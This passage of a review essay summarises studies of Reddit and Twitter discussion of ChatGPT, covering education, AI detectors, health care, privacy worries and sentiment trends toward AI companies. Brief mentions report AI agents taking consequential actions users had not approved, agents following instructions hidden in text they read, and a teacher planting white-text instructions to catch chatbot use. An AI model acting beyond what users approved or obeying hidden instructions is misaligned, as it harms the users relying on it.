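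The 61.6% figure is therefore better evidence about people discussing particular GPT models, and possibly about the bots in their forums, than about Reddit users in general. Xu and colleagues acknowledge they didn't identify what the negative entries were about.

### What students complained about

Many students complained about being accused of using ChatGPT in their assignments. *Accused* (2023) examined 49 Reddit threads about such accusations, posted between December 2022 and early June 2023, more than half of them after 1 May. Accusers usually relied on an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Commenters often called these detectors random number generators. Some teachers and students asked ChatGPT whether it had written an essay, a question it can't reliably answer.

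DeVito, Vallala and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Generative AI in Education*, found that these stories attracted far more discussion than their number would suggest. They collected 1,199 posts about generative AI in education, mostly over six months in 2024, along with 13,959 direct replies. They then read the posts about academic integrity and sorted many of them into four groups:

| Type of post | Posts | Replies | Replies per post |
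|---|---|---|---|
| Student reports a false accusation | 108 | 4,893 | 45 |
| Student cheated with AI and was caught | 33 | 126 | 4 |
| Student or classmates cheated and were not caught | 46 | 285 | 6 |
| Teacher believes a student cheated | 118 | 1,436 | 12 |

Reports of false accusations made up 9% of the posts but drew 35% of the replies. About 90% of these posts were negative. The researchers had only the students' word that they were innocent, and a student who did cheat has a reason to deny it. Even if some of the stories are untrue, many other users clearly found the situation worth discussing.

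These students were probably upset about the detector or the teacher rather than about ChatGPT. Among all student posts and replies about ethics and integrity, DeVito and colleagues counted 1,073 negative and 569 positive. On personalized learning, such as tutoring with AI, both students (64 positive to 44 negative) and teachers (291 to 187) were more positive than negative.

### What teachers complained about

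Teachers wrote more than students about cheating itself and about whether students were still learning. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) is the largest study of both groups. Yüce, Dai and colleagues collected 253,222 posts and comments about AI from 26 education subreddits, covering November 2022 to April 2026, and sorted them into 17 themes with LDA. They used a language model to infer whether each author was a student or teaching staff, based on up to five of the author's posts.

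Posts about academic integrity made up 37% of the collection. The largest theme, at 12%, was how to confront, grade and punish AI-written work. Teaching staff wrote 75% of the posts on that theme and 82% of those about whether AI was weakening students' critical thinking and other skills. The most popular post in the collection, with 22,888 upvotes, came from a teacher who recommended hiding instructions in white text in an assignment to catch students who paste it into a chatbot.

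The main subject varied by community:

- In r/Professors, 22% of posts and comments about AI were about confronting and punishing misconduct.
- In r/Teachers, which is mostly for school teachers, short emotional reactions to AI in the classroom came first, at 14%, followed by misconduct at 13% and the quality of learning at 12%.
- In r/College and r/UniUK, where students write most of the posts, detectors and false accusations came first, at 22% and 24%.

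These figures are approximate because the people who checked the themes often disagreed about closely related ones, such as false accusations and the punishment of misconduct.

Only 0.9% of the collection explicitly discussed AI replacing whole professions, while 10% expressed worry about people's own careers and the value of their degrees.

### Did teachers see both sides?

Gaba and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education*, compared 2,769 posts from r/teachers with 204 from r/teenagers and r/highschool. They used GPT-4 to label whether each post presented AI as helpful or harmful for learning, and a post could get both labels.

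| Content of the post | Students | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| AI harms learning | 40% | 55% |
| AI helps learning | 13% | 32% |
| Both | 2% | 7% |
| Neither | 50% | 20% |
| Cheating or academic integrity | 55% | 58% |
| AI detectors | 32% | 20% |
| Excitement or hope | 18% | 32% |

Teachers were more likely than students to mention harm and also more likely to mention benefits, largely because they were more likely to discuss learning at all. Half of students' posts took no position on learning, and these often dealt with grades or accusations instead. Among posts that did take a position, about 40% of teachers' posts mentioned a benefit, compared with 25% of students' posts.

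Only 7% of teachers' posts mentioned both help and harm from AI. If the two labels were unrelated, about 18% would have both (32% of 55%). So the mixture of opinion seems to come mainly from different posts making different points, rather than from teachers weighing both sides in the same post. Gaba and De Cristofaro conclude that teachers weigh the trade-offs of AI, and some clearly do. One called the fight against AI "a losing battle" and planned to teach students to use it as "a tool and not a crutch". Others could have praised AI in one post and criticized it in another.

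Some users argued about fairness between teachers and students. DeVito and colleagues describe a post with over 8,000 upvotes in which users disagreed about whether teachers could justify grading with AI while forbidding students to use it. In the posts that Gaba and De Cristofaro read, one teacher admitted to sending an email that ChatGPT had written, and another compared AI detectors to dowsing rods.

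Gaba and De Cristofaro also found that 77% of posts about detectors expressed negative emotion, compared with 63% of other posts. They found a gap of 19 percentage points among students and 10 among teachers, and argue that detectors do more emotional harm to students. There were so few student posts that the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The cause is also uncertain, because people tend to post about detectors after an accusation, which would be upsetting even if a teacher had made it without software.

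### How negative were education forums overall?

DeVito and colleagues found that 47% of posts and replies were negative and 38% were positive. Yüce and colleagues found 64% negative and 29% positive. Gaba and De Cristofaro found negative emotion in 66% of posts.

The search methods probably explain much of this. DeVito and colleagues searched for 15 phrases, including "AI teaching tools" and "AI and personalized learning", which would attract posts by people who want to use AI. Two of their five main sources were r/ChatGPT and r/ChatGPTautomation. Yüce and colleagues searched education forums for any mention of AI or a named tool, and a quarter of their collection came from r/Professors.

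Counting every comment equally also makes the discussion look more negative. A teacher who shares a good way to plan lessons may get a few replies, while an argument about cheating can run for days. Yüce and colleagues found a correlation of −0.72 between how positive a theme was and how many comments its posts received. Posts with emotional reactions to AI in the classroom averaged 37.5 comments, while posts comparing AI tools averaged 4.7.

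About 17% of threads included both teaching staff and students, and about a third of these were about AI detectors or punishment for misconduct. In the mixed threads, 71% of posts and comments by staff were negative, compared with 69% of those by students. The two groups differed more on practical help with AI, where students were about neutral and staff leaned negative.

The subjects also shifted over time. Detectors and false accusations took up 4.4 percentage points less of the discussion after June 2024 than before September 2023, while practical uses gained 2.1 points and redesigning exams and assignments gained 1.4. Yüce and colleagues call this a "practical turn", but it was only partial, because posts about punishing misconduct rose to 15% of the discussion in the last quarter of 2024, higher than their average in either earlier period.

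### Health care

People discussing ChatGPT in health care on Twitter seemed much more hopeful, though the result depends heavily on which tweets the researchers counted. *Public Versus Academic Discourse on ChatGPT in Health Care* (Baxter, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,138 tweets from December 2022 to March 2023 that mentioned ChatGPT together with a word such as "hospital", "nurse" or "patient". Four researchers labelled the tweets by hand and found 71% neutral, 22% positive and 7.5% negative.

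They then dropped the neutral tweets, most of which they say contained both positive and negative sentiment. Of the 1,806 tweets left, about 74% were positive, and their conclusion that sentiment was predominantly positive describes this smaller group. Dropping the neutral tweets removed many of the people with mixed feelings, whose views would have been especially useful for judging whether the public was hopeful or worried.

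Among the remaining tweets, the balance varied by topic:

- Tweets about ChatGPT improving daily life were 97% positive, and those about analysing symptoms or supporting diagnosis were 93% positive.
- Tweets about ChatGPT replacing health professionals were 29% negative.
- Tweets about bias and errors in its answers were 35% negative, and those about its reliance on data were 43% negative. Some of the latter warned doctors not to paste in patient information.
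- Tweets about mental health services were 52% negative, the highest share of any topic.

Supporters of ChatGPT in mental health care thought it could help people who couldn't afford therapy. Critics often focused on consent. Some were angry at Koko, a peer-support nonprofit, and accused it of testing ChatGPT on its users without asking them. The high share of negative posts may therefore partly reflect one news story from those months rather than a settled view of AI therapy.

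Baxter and colleagues compared the tweets with academic papers and found the public more optimistic about mental health uses and more likely to expect ChatGPT to replace health professionals soon. But they couldn't tell whether a tweet came from a professional or a patient, and the two groups face different risks.

In the Reddit collection of Yüce and colleagues, worry about careers was the largest theme in both r/nursing and r/medicalschool, at 32% and 31% of posts and comments about AI. Many users expected AI to take over only part of their work, and feared that hospitals would cut staff and leave the remaining people with the hardest and most stressful cases. Others doubted that this would happen soon. The writer of one of the most popular posts in r/nursing didn't expect their department to buy AI tools when it couldn't even replace a computer more than nine years old.

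## How prominent are worries about privacy and security?

Privacy and security make up a small share of posts about ChatGPT, about 1% to 3% in the subreddit r/ChatGPT, depending on the period and the method. Several other worries drew more posts in early 2023, but by late 2025 privacy ranked second among five broad worries in that subreddit. Some studies that make privacy look like a leading worry selected posts because they mentioned privacy, so they can show what people worry about but not how common the worry is.

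### How the claim changed in citation

*Privacy Concerns and ChatGPT* (Zaman, Joshi and Wu, 2026) cites Qi and colleagues as finding that privacy and security are "among the most frequently cited worries" about AI. In their preprint, however, Qi and colleagues report only that privacy and security were recurring themes in the negative comments, which does not necessarily mean they were common.

None of the ten largest topics in that preprint is about privacy. The smallest of the ten, on job automation, had 581 comments, or 1.7% of the collection, so any single topic about privacy must have been smaller. Comments about privacy could have been scattered across other topics, such as the one about OpenAI and the AI industry. The list of topics therefore doesn't show that worry about privacy was rare, but it gives no reason to call it one of the most frequent worries.

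Zaman and colleagues cite the 2024 journal version, which could go further than the preprint, but the University of Rochester's press release about that version doesn't suggest that it does. In the release, Hanjia Lyu, a doctoral student who worked on the study, lists the concerns of technology communities as ethics, the effects of AI on society, regulation and hallucination (when a chatbot makes things up). For other communities, the release mentions job replacement. It doesn't mention privacy as a concern for either group, though press releases leave a lot out.

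Zaman and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues again for the claim that people's scepticism about data storage, and about companies sharing data with advertisers, can be observed on Facebook, Reddit and X. But Qi and colleagues collected only Reddit comments. Both citations come from the opening pages, which explain why the subject matters, and the findings Zaman and colleagues report from their own data don't depend on either one.

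### What share of posts are about privacy?

In the largest count, security researchers searched about 2.5 million posts from r/ChatGPT and found that 30,240, or 1.2%, concerned security or privacy. They presented the work at an IEEE conference in 2025. The table shows the three largest categories within those 30,240 posts. The last column multiplies each category's share by 1.2% to give its share of all the posts searched.

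| Concern | Share of security and privacy posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of data | 43.7% | 0.5% |
| Security | 28.9% | 0.3% |
| Use of data | 22.5% | 0.3% |

So even the most common of these worries, about what the company collects, appeared in roughly one post in 190.

A second study of the same forum, *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), found a slightly higher share. It used a language model to label 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025, and 1.6% of them, or about 2,200, were marked as expressing privacy concerns. The share was 0.8% in January 2023 and 2.6% in November 2025.

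The two counts probably used different units. Dai and colleagues counted only posts that start a discussion, and excluded deleted posts, very short ones and those with fewer than two comments. The security researchers' total of 2.5 million is so much larger that it almost certainly includes comments. Many comments in a thread about privacy don't mention privacy, such as a reply that just says "same here", so counting comments would tend to lower the share.

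Both figures are approximate, since a program that wrongly flags one post in a hundred could make a true share of 1.2% look nearly twice as large. But both counts would have to be far too low for privacy to have been one of the main subjects in r/ChatGPT over these years.

A share of 2.6% is also more significant than it sounds, because posts in r/ChatGPT cover so many subjects that few reach 5%. In November 2025, only 1.6% of posts were about programming and 1.2% about education. People were still using ChatGPT to write code and do homework, but they had mostly stopped finding it worth posting about.

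The 1% to 3% is also not the percentage of users who are worried. Someone who is uneasy about privacy may avoid typing in anything personal and never mention it, and someone who gave up ChatGPT for that reason probably doesn't post in a forum for its users.

### What privacy-selected posts can show

Several studies of Twitter start from the opposite end and look only at tweets about privacy. For *Understanding privacy concerns in ChatGPT* (2024), the researchers took 500,000 tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, cleaned the text, and used a list of keywords to pick out those about privacy. About 11,000 remained. They then ran LDA, the topic model described earlier, on this smaller set and identified three areas of concern:

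- companies exploiting data that is already public
- companies exploiting what users type into the chatbot
- outsiders gaining access to data without permission

The researchers also surveyed 67 ChatGPT users, and they conclude that people were especially apprehensive about unauthorized access.

The topic modelling in *Understanding privacy concerns in ChatGPT* is useful for learning what people's privacy worries are. It can't show how they compare with worries about jobs or cheating, because the keyword filter had already removed the tweets about those subjects. The paper describes using 15 training passes to help identify privacy-related themes. More passes may give tidier topics, but every topic will still come from tweets that matched a privacy word.

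The 11,000 tweets in the keyword sample are 2.2% of the 500,000. That share is close to the Reddit figures, but it mainly measures how often people used the words on the list, not how many tweets were about privacy. Like other keyword samples, this one probably includes irrelevant posts, such as tweets about job security.

Zaman and colleagues read the posts that their keyword searches returned and discarded the irrelevant ones. Their first search of three subreddits used words such as "privacy", "trust" and "security" and returned about 1,000 posts, of which they kept 150. A second search added "distrust", "sensitive" and "private" and returned another 1,300. They kept 426 posts in total, or about 19% of the results. If the same proportion held for the 11,000 tweets, only about 2,000 would be about privacy, or 0.4% of the original 500,000. The word lists and platforms differ, so this figure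 is only illustrative, but it shows why somebody needs to read at least a sample of the matches in a keyword count.

The way posts are selected can also make a result look more surprising than it is. *ChatGPT Through the Users' Eyes* (Al-kfairy, Al-Adaileh and Sendaba, 2025) analysed about 11,000 tweets from November 2022 to January 2024 to study how people saw ChatGPT's security and privacy. Positive tweets often praised its efficiency and usefulness, while negative ones were mostly about privacy risks and ethics. Those complaints are to be expected in a collection meant to cover privacy and security. The praise is more informative because it suggests that many people who discuss the risks also see the benefits, or at least that people who see the benefits and people who worry about the risks both post about the subject.

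The tone of tweets about ChatGPT and privacy is hard to interpret. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Public Sentiment Towards ChatGPT's Privacy Implications*, Tang and Bashir (2024) found the overall sentiment largely neutral but also described the public as highly sensitive to privacy and security breaches. Both can be true, since a tweet like "Turn off your chat history before you paste in a contract" is neutral in tone but shows clear concern about privacy.

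The two kinds of study complement each other on AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners. In r/ChatGPT, Dai and colleagues found privacy concerns in only 0.4% of posts about feeling attached to ChatGPT or treating it as a companion. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) searched 79 subreddits about companion apps for words connected with privacy, then filtered the results in two stages. Selecting posts this way made it possible to study the concerns in detail, but not to show how common they are. The low figure from r/ChatGPT doesn't mean that hardly anyone with an AI companion cares about privacy, and it may not apply to users of companion apps at all, since those apps come from many companies.

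### How users warn, advise and give up

Reading posts shows how people deal with their worries more clearly than counting posts does. Zaman and colleagues read 426 posts and about 1,900 comments from r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI and r/privacy, written between November 2022 and May 2025.

Many users warned that OpenAI might store what people typed or that its staff could see it. Others replied that they had only just realized this, or shared similar fears. Over time these warnings became informal rules to treat ChatGPT like a public place and assume that it saved everything.

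Others gave practical advice. One person might explain step by step how to turn off the chat history, and others would confirm that it worked, correct a detail or suggest another way. More technical users often recommended running a language model on your own computer, so that the text never reaches a company's servers. Zaman and colleagues found that this advice often reduced the fear expressed in a discussion, and that some people tried it or changed their settings.

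Some users were resigned to losing control over their data in exchange for a convenient service. They thought constant worry was pointless and kept using ChatGPT.

Zaman and colleagues call warnings, rules and resignation the dominant themes, but they don't report how many posts contained each. As a check, they ran a topic model, which produced groups about data retention, security settings and running models locally. These groups match what they had found by reading. The check supports their account of these 426 posts, but it doesn't show that the posts are typical of Reddit, and one of the three sources was a forum for people who care about privacy.

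The security researchers who studied r/ChatGPT describe a similar range of attitudes in a much larger collection. Some users were careful about what they shared, and some wanted to know how the company collected, used and stored their data. Others put convenience first and played down the risks, and some were resigned to sharing data as an unavoidable part of life online. Two teams using different methods found much the same range, so it is unlikely to be only a product of how one team read the posts.

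The number of privacy posts is also an imperfect measure of worry. People who have given up on privacy have little reason to keep posting about it, and forum members don't need to repeat a rule that everyone there already knows. A fall in the share of privacy posts could therefore mean that users felt reassured or that they had stopped arguing.

### Fear for one's own data and fear of AI-aided crime

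Worries about privacy and security include at least two different fears. One is that a company will misuse or fail to protect the information people give it. The other is that criminals will use AI against people. Tang and Bashir found both in the tweets they studied, where data privacy and malicious phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) were among the most popular topics.

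ChatGPT users can reduce the risk to their personal data by typing in less, changing the settings or choosing a model that runs locally. These steps don't protect against a convincing phishing email, which can reach someone who has never used a chatbot. A person who worries about phishing may still be impressed by how well ChatGPT writes and happy to use it at work, whereas a person who distrusts OpenAI with personal data objects to the company itself.

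Another popular topic that Tang and Bashir found was concern about employees' data in the workplace. Baxter and colleagues found a related concern on Twitter, in warnings to doctors about patient information. Someone who pastes other people's information into a chatbot may put only those people at risk, and they may never find out.

Studies that use similar labels may be counting different things. Dai and colleagues count only concerns about data leaks or exposure, which leaves out most AI-aided crime. More than a quarter of the security researchers' 1.2% comes from a broad security category. The three areas in *Understanding privacy concerns in ChatGPT* are all about data. Al-kfairy and colleagues report worry about both data privacy and the misuse of AI, but their summary doesn't give a separate size for each. Combining the two makes "privacy and security" look like a bigger worry than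 either one is alone.

The term "privacy and security" has recently broadened to cover the behavior of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending emails or editing files. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which covers Reddit posts about harms from AI, includes a category on the privacy and security of these agents. Most posts in that category describe an agent doing something consequential that the user hadn't approved and couldn't stop in time. Some describe prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a text that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Such an attack can expose private data, but many of these users seem to worry mainly about losing control of their own software.

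### Has the worry grown?

News events have caused at least some of the changes over time. The security researchers tested for this in r/ChatGPT with an interrupted time series, a regression that checks whether a trend changes at a known event. In its usual form, for a single event at time T, the equation is:

yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

yₜ is the number of posts in week t, and Dₜ is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the event, and εₜ is the part the equation doesn't explain. The two interesting numbers are β₂, the immediate jump, and β₃, the change in the trend.

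Suppose people write a steady 20 posts a week about data-protection law. When a country bans ChatGPT, the number jumps to 60, then falls by 5 a week. The jump (β₂) is 40 and the change in weekly trend (β₃) is −5, so discussion returns to its original level after eight weeks. A jump that fades like this shows a reaction to the news, while a positive β₃ would suggest that the event had started a longer-term rise in discussion.

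The researchers found that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI increased concern about sharing data with third parties. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, over violations of the European Union's data-protection law, intensified discussion of whether OpenAI complied with such rules. In both cases, the concern that grew was closely related to the event, which makes it more plausible that the event caused the increase.

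In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy banned ChatGPT less than two weeks later, and the Italian regulator mentioned the bug when it announced the ban. The two events were so close together that a regression on weekly data can't easily distinguish reactions to the bug from reactions to the ban.

Over the longer term, privacy posts did become more common. The simplest comparison uses the two monthly figures from Dai and colleagues, 0.8% in January 2023 and 2.6% in November 2025, which gives an increase of 3.25 times. Yet they print a multiplier of 1.7. This is because they calculate it from a straight line fitted to the whole period:

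multiplier = (a + bT) / a

In this formula, a is the fitted share at the start, b is the fitted change per day, and T is the number of days. The average over the whole period was about 1.6%, so a line that rises by a factor of 1.7 would run from roughly 1.2% to 2.0%. The actual share was below that line in January 2023 and above it in November 2025.

At the forum's average volume, the January figure represents only about 30 posts about privacy and the November figure about 100, so an unusual month could change the 3.25 considerably. The 1.7 uses nearly three years of data, but it rests on the assumption that the share rose steadily. The increase remained statistically significant after Dai and colleagues corrected for testing 86 different subjects, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Overall, the share seems to have roughly doubled, and perhaps more.

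Dai and colleagues connect the increase to people sharing more personal information with ChatGPT and using it for more intimate purposes, often for emotional support. Their comparison of two such uses partly supports this:

| Posts about | Share that mention privacy concerns |
|---|---|
| Emotional support or therapy | 3.5% |
| Attachment or companionship | 0.4% |
| All subjects | 1.6% |

The first two rows leave out posts about both. They represent only about 66 and 10 posts, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Dai and colleagues estimate that therapy posts were 8.3 times as likely to mention privacy, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4 to 15.6. One possible reason is that people who post about therapy often discuss whether using ChatGPT for it is a good idea, and privacy is an obvious objection. People who post about a companion more often describe its personality and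 how talking to it feels.

However, posts about therapy can't explain much of the overall increase. They made up 3.0% of the forum in November 2025. If 3.5% of them mentioned privacy, therapy posts mentioning privacy would make up about 0.1% of all posts, whereas the share of privacy posts had risen by 1.8 percentage points. Even if therapy posts had become twice as likely to mention privacy by then, most of the increase would have come from posts on other topics.

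One plausible explanation is ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and which lets the chatbot remember details from earlier conversations. Posts about memory and saved data rose from 0.8% of the forum to 3.1%. Posts that Dai and colleagues label "cross-chat data leaks" rose from 0.3% to 3.1%. The label seems to refer to details from one conversation turning up in another. People who see ChatGPT bring up an old conversation are reminded that it keeps records.

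Agents may have added to the growth since then. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports that concern about agents' privacy and security accelerated rapidly, while complaints about employers adopting AI too early grew steadily. But the study looked for types of harm whose posts grew faster than its collection as a whole, and picked this one as an example of rapid growth. Its result is good evidence that worry about agents has increased, but much weaker evidence about worry over privacy in general.

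### How privacy ranks among other worries

The same labels from r/ChatGPT make it possible to compare privacy with other worries in a collection that nobody had selected for privacy. Dai and colleagues tracked five broad worries about AI and its effects:

| Worry | January 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts, risks and controversies | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Ethical, legal or copyright concerns | 2.3% | 0.7% |
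| Collapse of society or threats to human existence | 1.9% | 1.3% (April 2025) |
| Perceived bias in ChatGPT's answers | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Privacy | 0.8% | 2.6% |

Privacy ranked last of the five concerns in January 2023 and second in November 2025. For the third row, Dai and colleagues give a later peak in April 2025 instead of the November figure, and that peak was half the final figure for privacy. Privacy rose in the ranking partly because worries about it became more common and partly because people lost interest in copyright and bias.

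Everyday complaints were much more common than any of these except the first. In November 2025, 7.8% of posts complained about changes to the product, 7.2% were about error messages and technical problems, and 5.4% were about censorship or content rules. Privacy would rank low among the things that bothered users.

Rankings also depend on how researchers divide up the subjects. The first row of the table is a broad category, and no separate row covers jobs. Splitting that category into smaller worries could put privacy first. Widening the definition of privacy to include leaks between chats could do the same, since the combined share would be between 3.1%, if the two sets of posts overlap completely, and 5.7%, if they don't overlap at all.

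Evidence from other collections is thinner. *AI revolution or ethical dilemma* (Hedrih, 2024) summarizes the negative opinions in Ng and Chow's 4.2 million tweets as doubts about ChatGPT's credibility, possible bias, ethical issues, and the employment rights of data labellers and programmers. Privacy isn't on that list, but the tweets end on 1 March 2023, before the chat-history bug and Italy's ban, the two events that did most to make privacy news that spring. *Revealing the dark and bright sides of ChatGPT*, a study of Reddit posts, names threats to privacy and security as one of eight "dark sides", which also include job displacement, cheating and addiction. This shows that the worry was present, but the study's list doesn't rank it against the others.

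One study suggests that these worries are more prominent. Anggraini, Widodo and Albert examined 35,433 social media discussions of generative AI and found 45% of them negative. They reported that the negative discussions focused mainly on privacy, data security and ethics. If "mainly" means more than half, then at least 22% of all the discussions were complaints about these three subjects, many times the share that anyone found in r/ChatGPT. Ethics could account for most of that, since it can include copyright, bias and cheating. The study gives no separate figure for privacy, so it is unclear how privacy ranks.

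The counts from r/ChatGPT are therefore the best available basis for a ranking, although they describe only one forum of people who use the product. Based on these counts, the phrase "among the most frequently cited worries" seems to fit that forum in late 2025, at least compared with other broad worries about AI. It fits less well for the first half of 2023, the period that Qi and colleagues studied.

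## How has the mood on Reddit changed since 2023?

The rise in privacy posts was part of a broader change on Reddit. Between late 2022 and late 2025, posts about OpenAI became much more negative, while posts about Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, became more positive. Over most of the same period, trust in generative AI was slightly more common than distrust. The tone changed partly because tips, questions and predictions became rarer in r/ChatGPT and complaints about the product became more common.

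### Opposite trends for OpenAI and Anthropic

Rahimzadeh and colleagues collected 668,063 posts and used a language model, which found a named AI company or model in 363,546 of them. They labelled sentiment only in posts that named just one. Of these, 38% were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. The figures mostly describe OpenAI, because r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI supplied 68% of the whole collection.

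To measure trends, the researchers used the Theil–Sen estimate, which calculates the slope between every pair of weeks and takes the median:

slope = median of (yⱼ − yᵢ) / (j − i)

Here yᵢ is the share of posts in week i with a given sentiment, such as negative. A single week with unusually many negative posts barely affects the median. For negative posts about OpenAI, the slope was 0.116 percentage points a week, which adds up to 18.8 points over 162 weeks. The table shows the total change for the four companies with more than about a year of data.

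| Company | Weeks | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 162 | −1.3 | −18.9 | +18.8 |
| Google | 141 | −1.0 | −11.3 | +14.6 |
| Meta | 140 | +12.5 | −11.4 | −2.7 |
| Anthropic | 100 | +12.2 | +1.3 | −14.0 |

Changes of less than 3 points in this table aren't statistically significant. The rows don't add up to exactly zero because the researchers fitted each trend separately. Posts about xAI and DeepSeek, which cover only about a year, showed no clear trend.

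Negative posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, and neutral posts fell from about 45% to 33%. Negative posts about Anthropic fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025, and positive posts rose from about 20% to 35%. The fitted changes for Anthropic are smaller than these start and end figures suggest, so the first or last weeks were probably unusual. Positive posts about Anthropic first outnumbered negative ones in the week of 20 October 2025, and they stayed ahead until the data ended in December.

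Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that 36.7% of posts about Anthropic's models were negative in forums about Claude, compared with 28.7% elsewhere. Claude's good results therefore don't seem to come from a friendly forum, even though 86% of the posts about Anthropic were in r/ClaudeAI. This comparison covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether the membership of r/ClaudeAI changed. If programmers who liked Claude's coding tools joined in 2025, the tone could have improved without any earlier user changing their mind.

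### Why another study found more trust than distrust

Pessianzadeh and colleagues used posts from 39 subreddits, written between 30 November 2022 and 30 June 2025, to study whether people trusted generative AI. They defined trust as a willingness to rely on a system, with positive expectations of it. They defined distrust as active suspicion, not just a lack of trust, so one post could express both trust and distrust.

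| Label | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 71,431 | 31% |
| Distrust | 60,668 | 26% |
| Both | 2,962 | 1% |
| Neither | 95,513 | 41% |

Excluding the last two rows, 54% of the remaining posts expressed trust. In most months, trust made up 30% to 35% of posts and distrust 20% to 30%. Distrust peaked around OpenAI's developer conference in November 2023. The conference may not have been the cause, because OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, later that month. Complaints in r/ChatGPT that the chatbot had recently got worse also peaked that month.

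People mostly judged generative AI by how well it worked for them, and personal experience was the main reason for both trust and distrust. About 95% of posts expressing trust referred to competence, and 88% of those expressing distrust referred to unreliability. Only 16% of the distrustful posts suggested that AI meant harm. Pessianzadeh summarizes users' questions as "Does it work? Is it accurate? Can I rely on it?" in Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*

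The exact shares for these reasons are doubtful. The language models labelled transparency as a reason in nearly half of the posts expressing trust, but in a hand-labelled sample, most labellers agreed on it in only about one trusting post in ten. Practical concerns were still the most common in both sets of labels. The researchers also told Drexel University that people may express ethical concerns less explicitly on social media, which would make those concerns look rarer than they are.

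Business leaders, academics and software developers expressed more trust than distrust, while people classed as the general public expressed more distrust. A language model inferred these groups from the posts. Someone who mentions a programming job is easy to classify, but the "general public" group may partly consist of people who criticize AI without mentioning any use of it.

Differences in labelling probably explain much of why trust leads in one study while negative posts outnumber positive ones by almost two to one in the other. Pessianzadeh and colleagues count trust that a post only implies, and one of their examples is a student using ChatGPT to make a physics cheat sheet. Rahimzadeh and colleagues told their language model to label a post positive only if the writer explicitly praised the system or reported a good experience. Questions, shared prompts and excitement about trying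 something new counted as neutral. A mildly favourable post could therefore count as trust in one study and as neutral in the other.

A person can also trust a tool and still be angry, for example at losing access to it.

The studies used different posts too. Just under half of those in the trust study came from r/ChatGPT. The rest came from subreddits such as r/LocalLLaMA, where people run models on their own computers, and r/replika, a forum about a companion chatbot. The trust study's data also ends before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, which caused a wave of complaints. The missing months should make a fairly small difference, since at 0.116 points a week, negative posts about OpenAI would rise by only about 3 points in half a year.

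The two trends also conflict less than they appear to. By June 2025, the share of posts about OpenAI that were negative had risen by about 16 percentage points, based on the fitted trend. If distrust in r/ChatGPT had risen by the same amount and nothing had changed elsewhere, distrust in the whole collection would have risen by about 7 points, which would fit within its usual monthly range of 20% to 30%. Labelling the same posts for trust and sentiment would show how much of the remaining difference is real.

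### What people stopped posting about

Dai and colleagues tracked what people wrote about in r/ChatGPT rather than their tone, and they didn't choose the subjects in advance. Their method had four steps:

1. As in BERTopic, a language model turned each post into a list of numbers.
2. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learned 128 patterns that recur in these lists. It had to reconstruct each post from only four patterns, which pushes each pattern towards a distinct idea.
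3. Another language model looked at posts that matched a pattern and described what they had in common, such as "job applications and resumes".
4. The researchers dropped 42 patterns that were too general, too rare, or about images, video or product releases. A language model then judged whether each post matched each of the other 86.

A post could therefore count towards several subjects. Two other ways of finding patterns produced mostly similar subjects, including therapy, so the results don't depend much on using a sparse autoencoder.

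Dai and colleagues fitted a straight line to each subject's daily share of posts and tested whether that share had changed by more than 10% over the three years. The table compares the first and last months for some of the subjects that changed.

| Subject | January 2023 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and how to write them | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Predictions about future AI | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Questions about access, versions and prices | 5.3% | 2.5% |
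| Users' own projects | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| How language models represent knowledge | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Error messages and technical problems | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Frustration about product updates | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 1.5% | 4.2% |

The increases in the last two rows are less certain than the other changes because they were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing 86 subjects.

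Dai and colleagues explain many of these changes by what users think is worth posting. People tend to post about things that are new or that provoke strong feelings. In early 2023, getting ChatGPT to write a working program was new enough to post about. By November 2025 it was routine, and the share of posts about programming had fallen from 5.0% to 1.6%, even though the number of ChatGPT users kept growing. Some programmers may also have moved to more specialized forums.

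Similarly, the fall in posts about ethics, law and copyright doesn't show that users had stopped objecting to how companies collect training data. As with privacy, they may have got tired of repeating the argument or moved it to a forum such as r/aiwars.

Complaints can rise even if the product hasn't got worse, because someone who uses ChatGPT for work every day has more reason to complain about a failure than someone who is trying it for fun. As people learned what to expect from ChatGPT, the share of help requests about how to use it or for general guidance fell from 61% to 26%, while the share about it not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%.

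This helps explain the trend in sentiment about OpenAI, since 86% of the posts used to measure it came from r/ChatGPT. Rahimzadeh and colleagues would label most of the first five subjects in the table neutral. Together, the five fell from 24.8% to 10.5% of posts, a drop of about 14 points, although some posts count towards more than one subject. Neutral posts about OpenAI fell by 12 to 19 points, depending on whether we use the start and end figures or the fitted line. So the forum probably looks less neutral partly because a smaller share of its posts give tips or ask basic questions. A change in the forum's rules in mid-2024 also reduced posts about users' own projects.

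People who expressed a view also became more critical, so the loss of neutral posts can't explain the whole trend. In late 2022, about 27% of posts about OpenAI were negative and 28% positive. By late 2025, about 46% were negative and 21% positive. The ratio of negative to positive posts rose from about one to one to more than two to one, whereas losing only neutral posts would have left it unchanged.

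### Emotional support and attachment after GPT-4o

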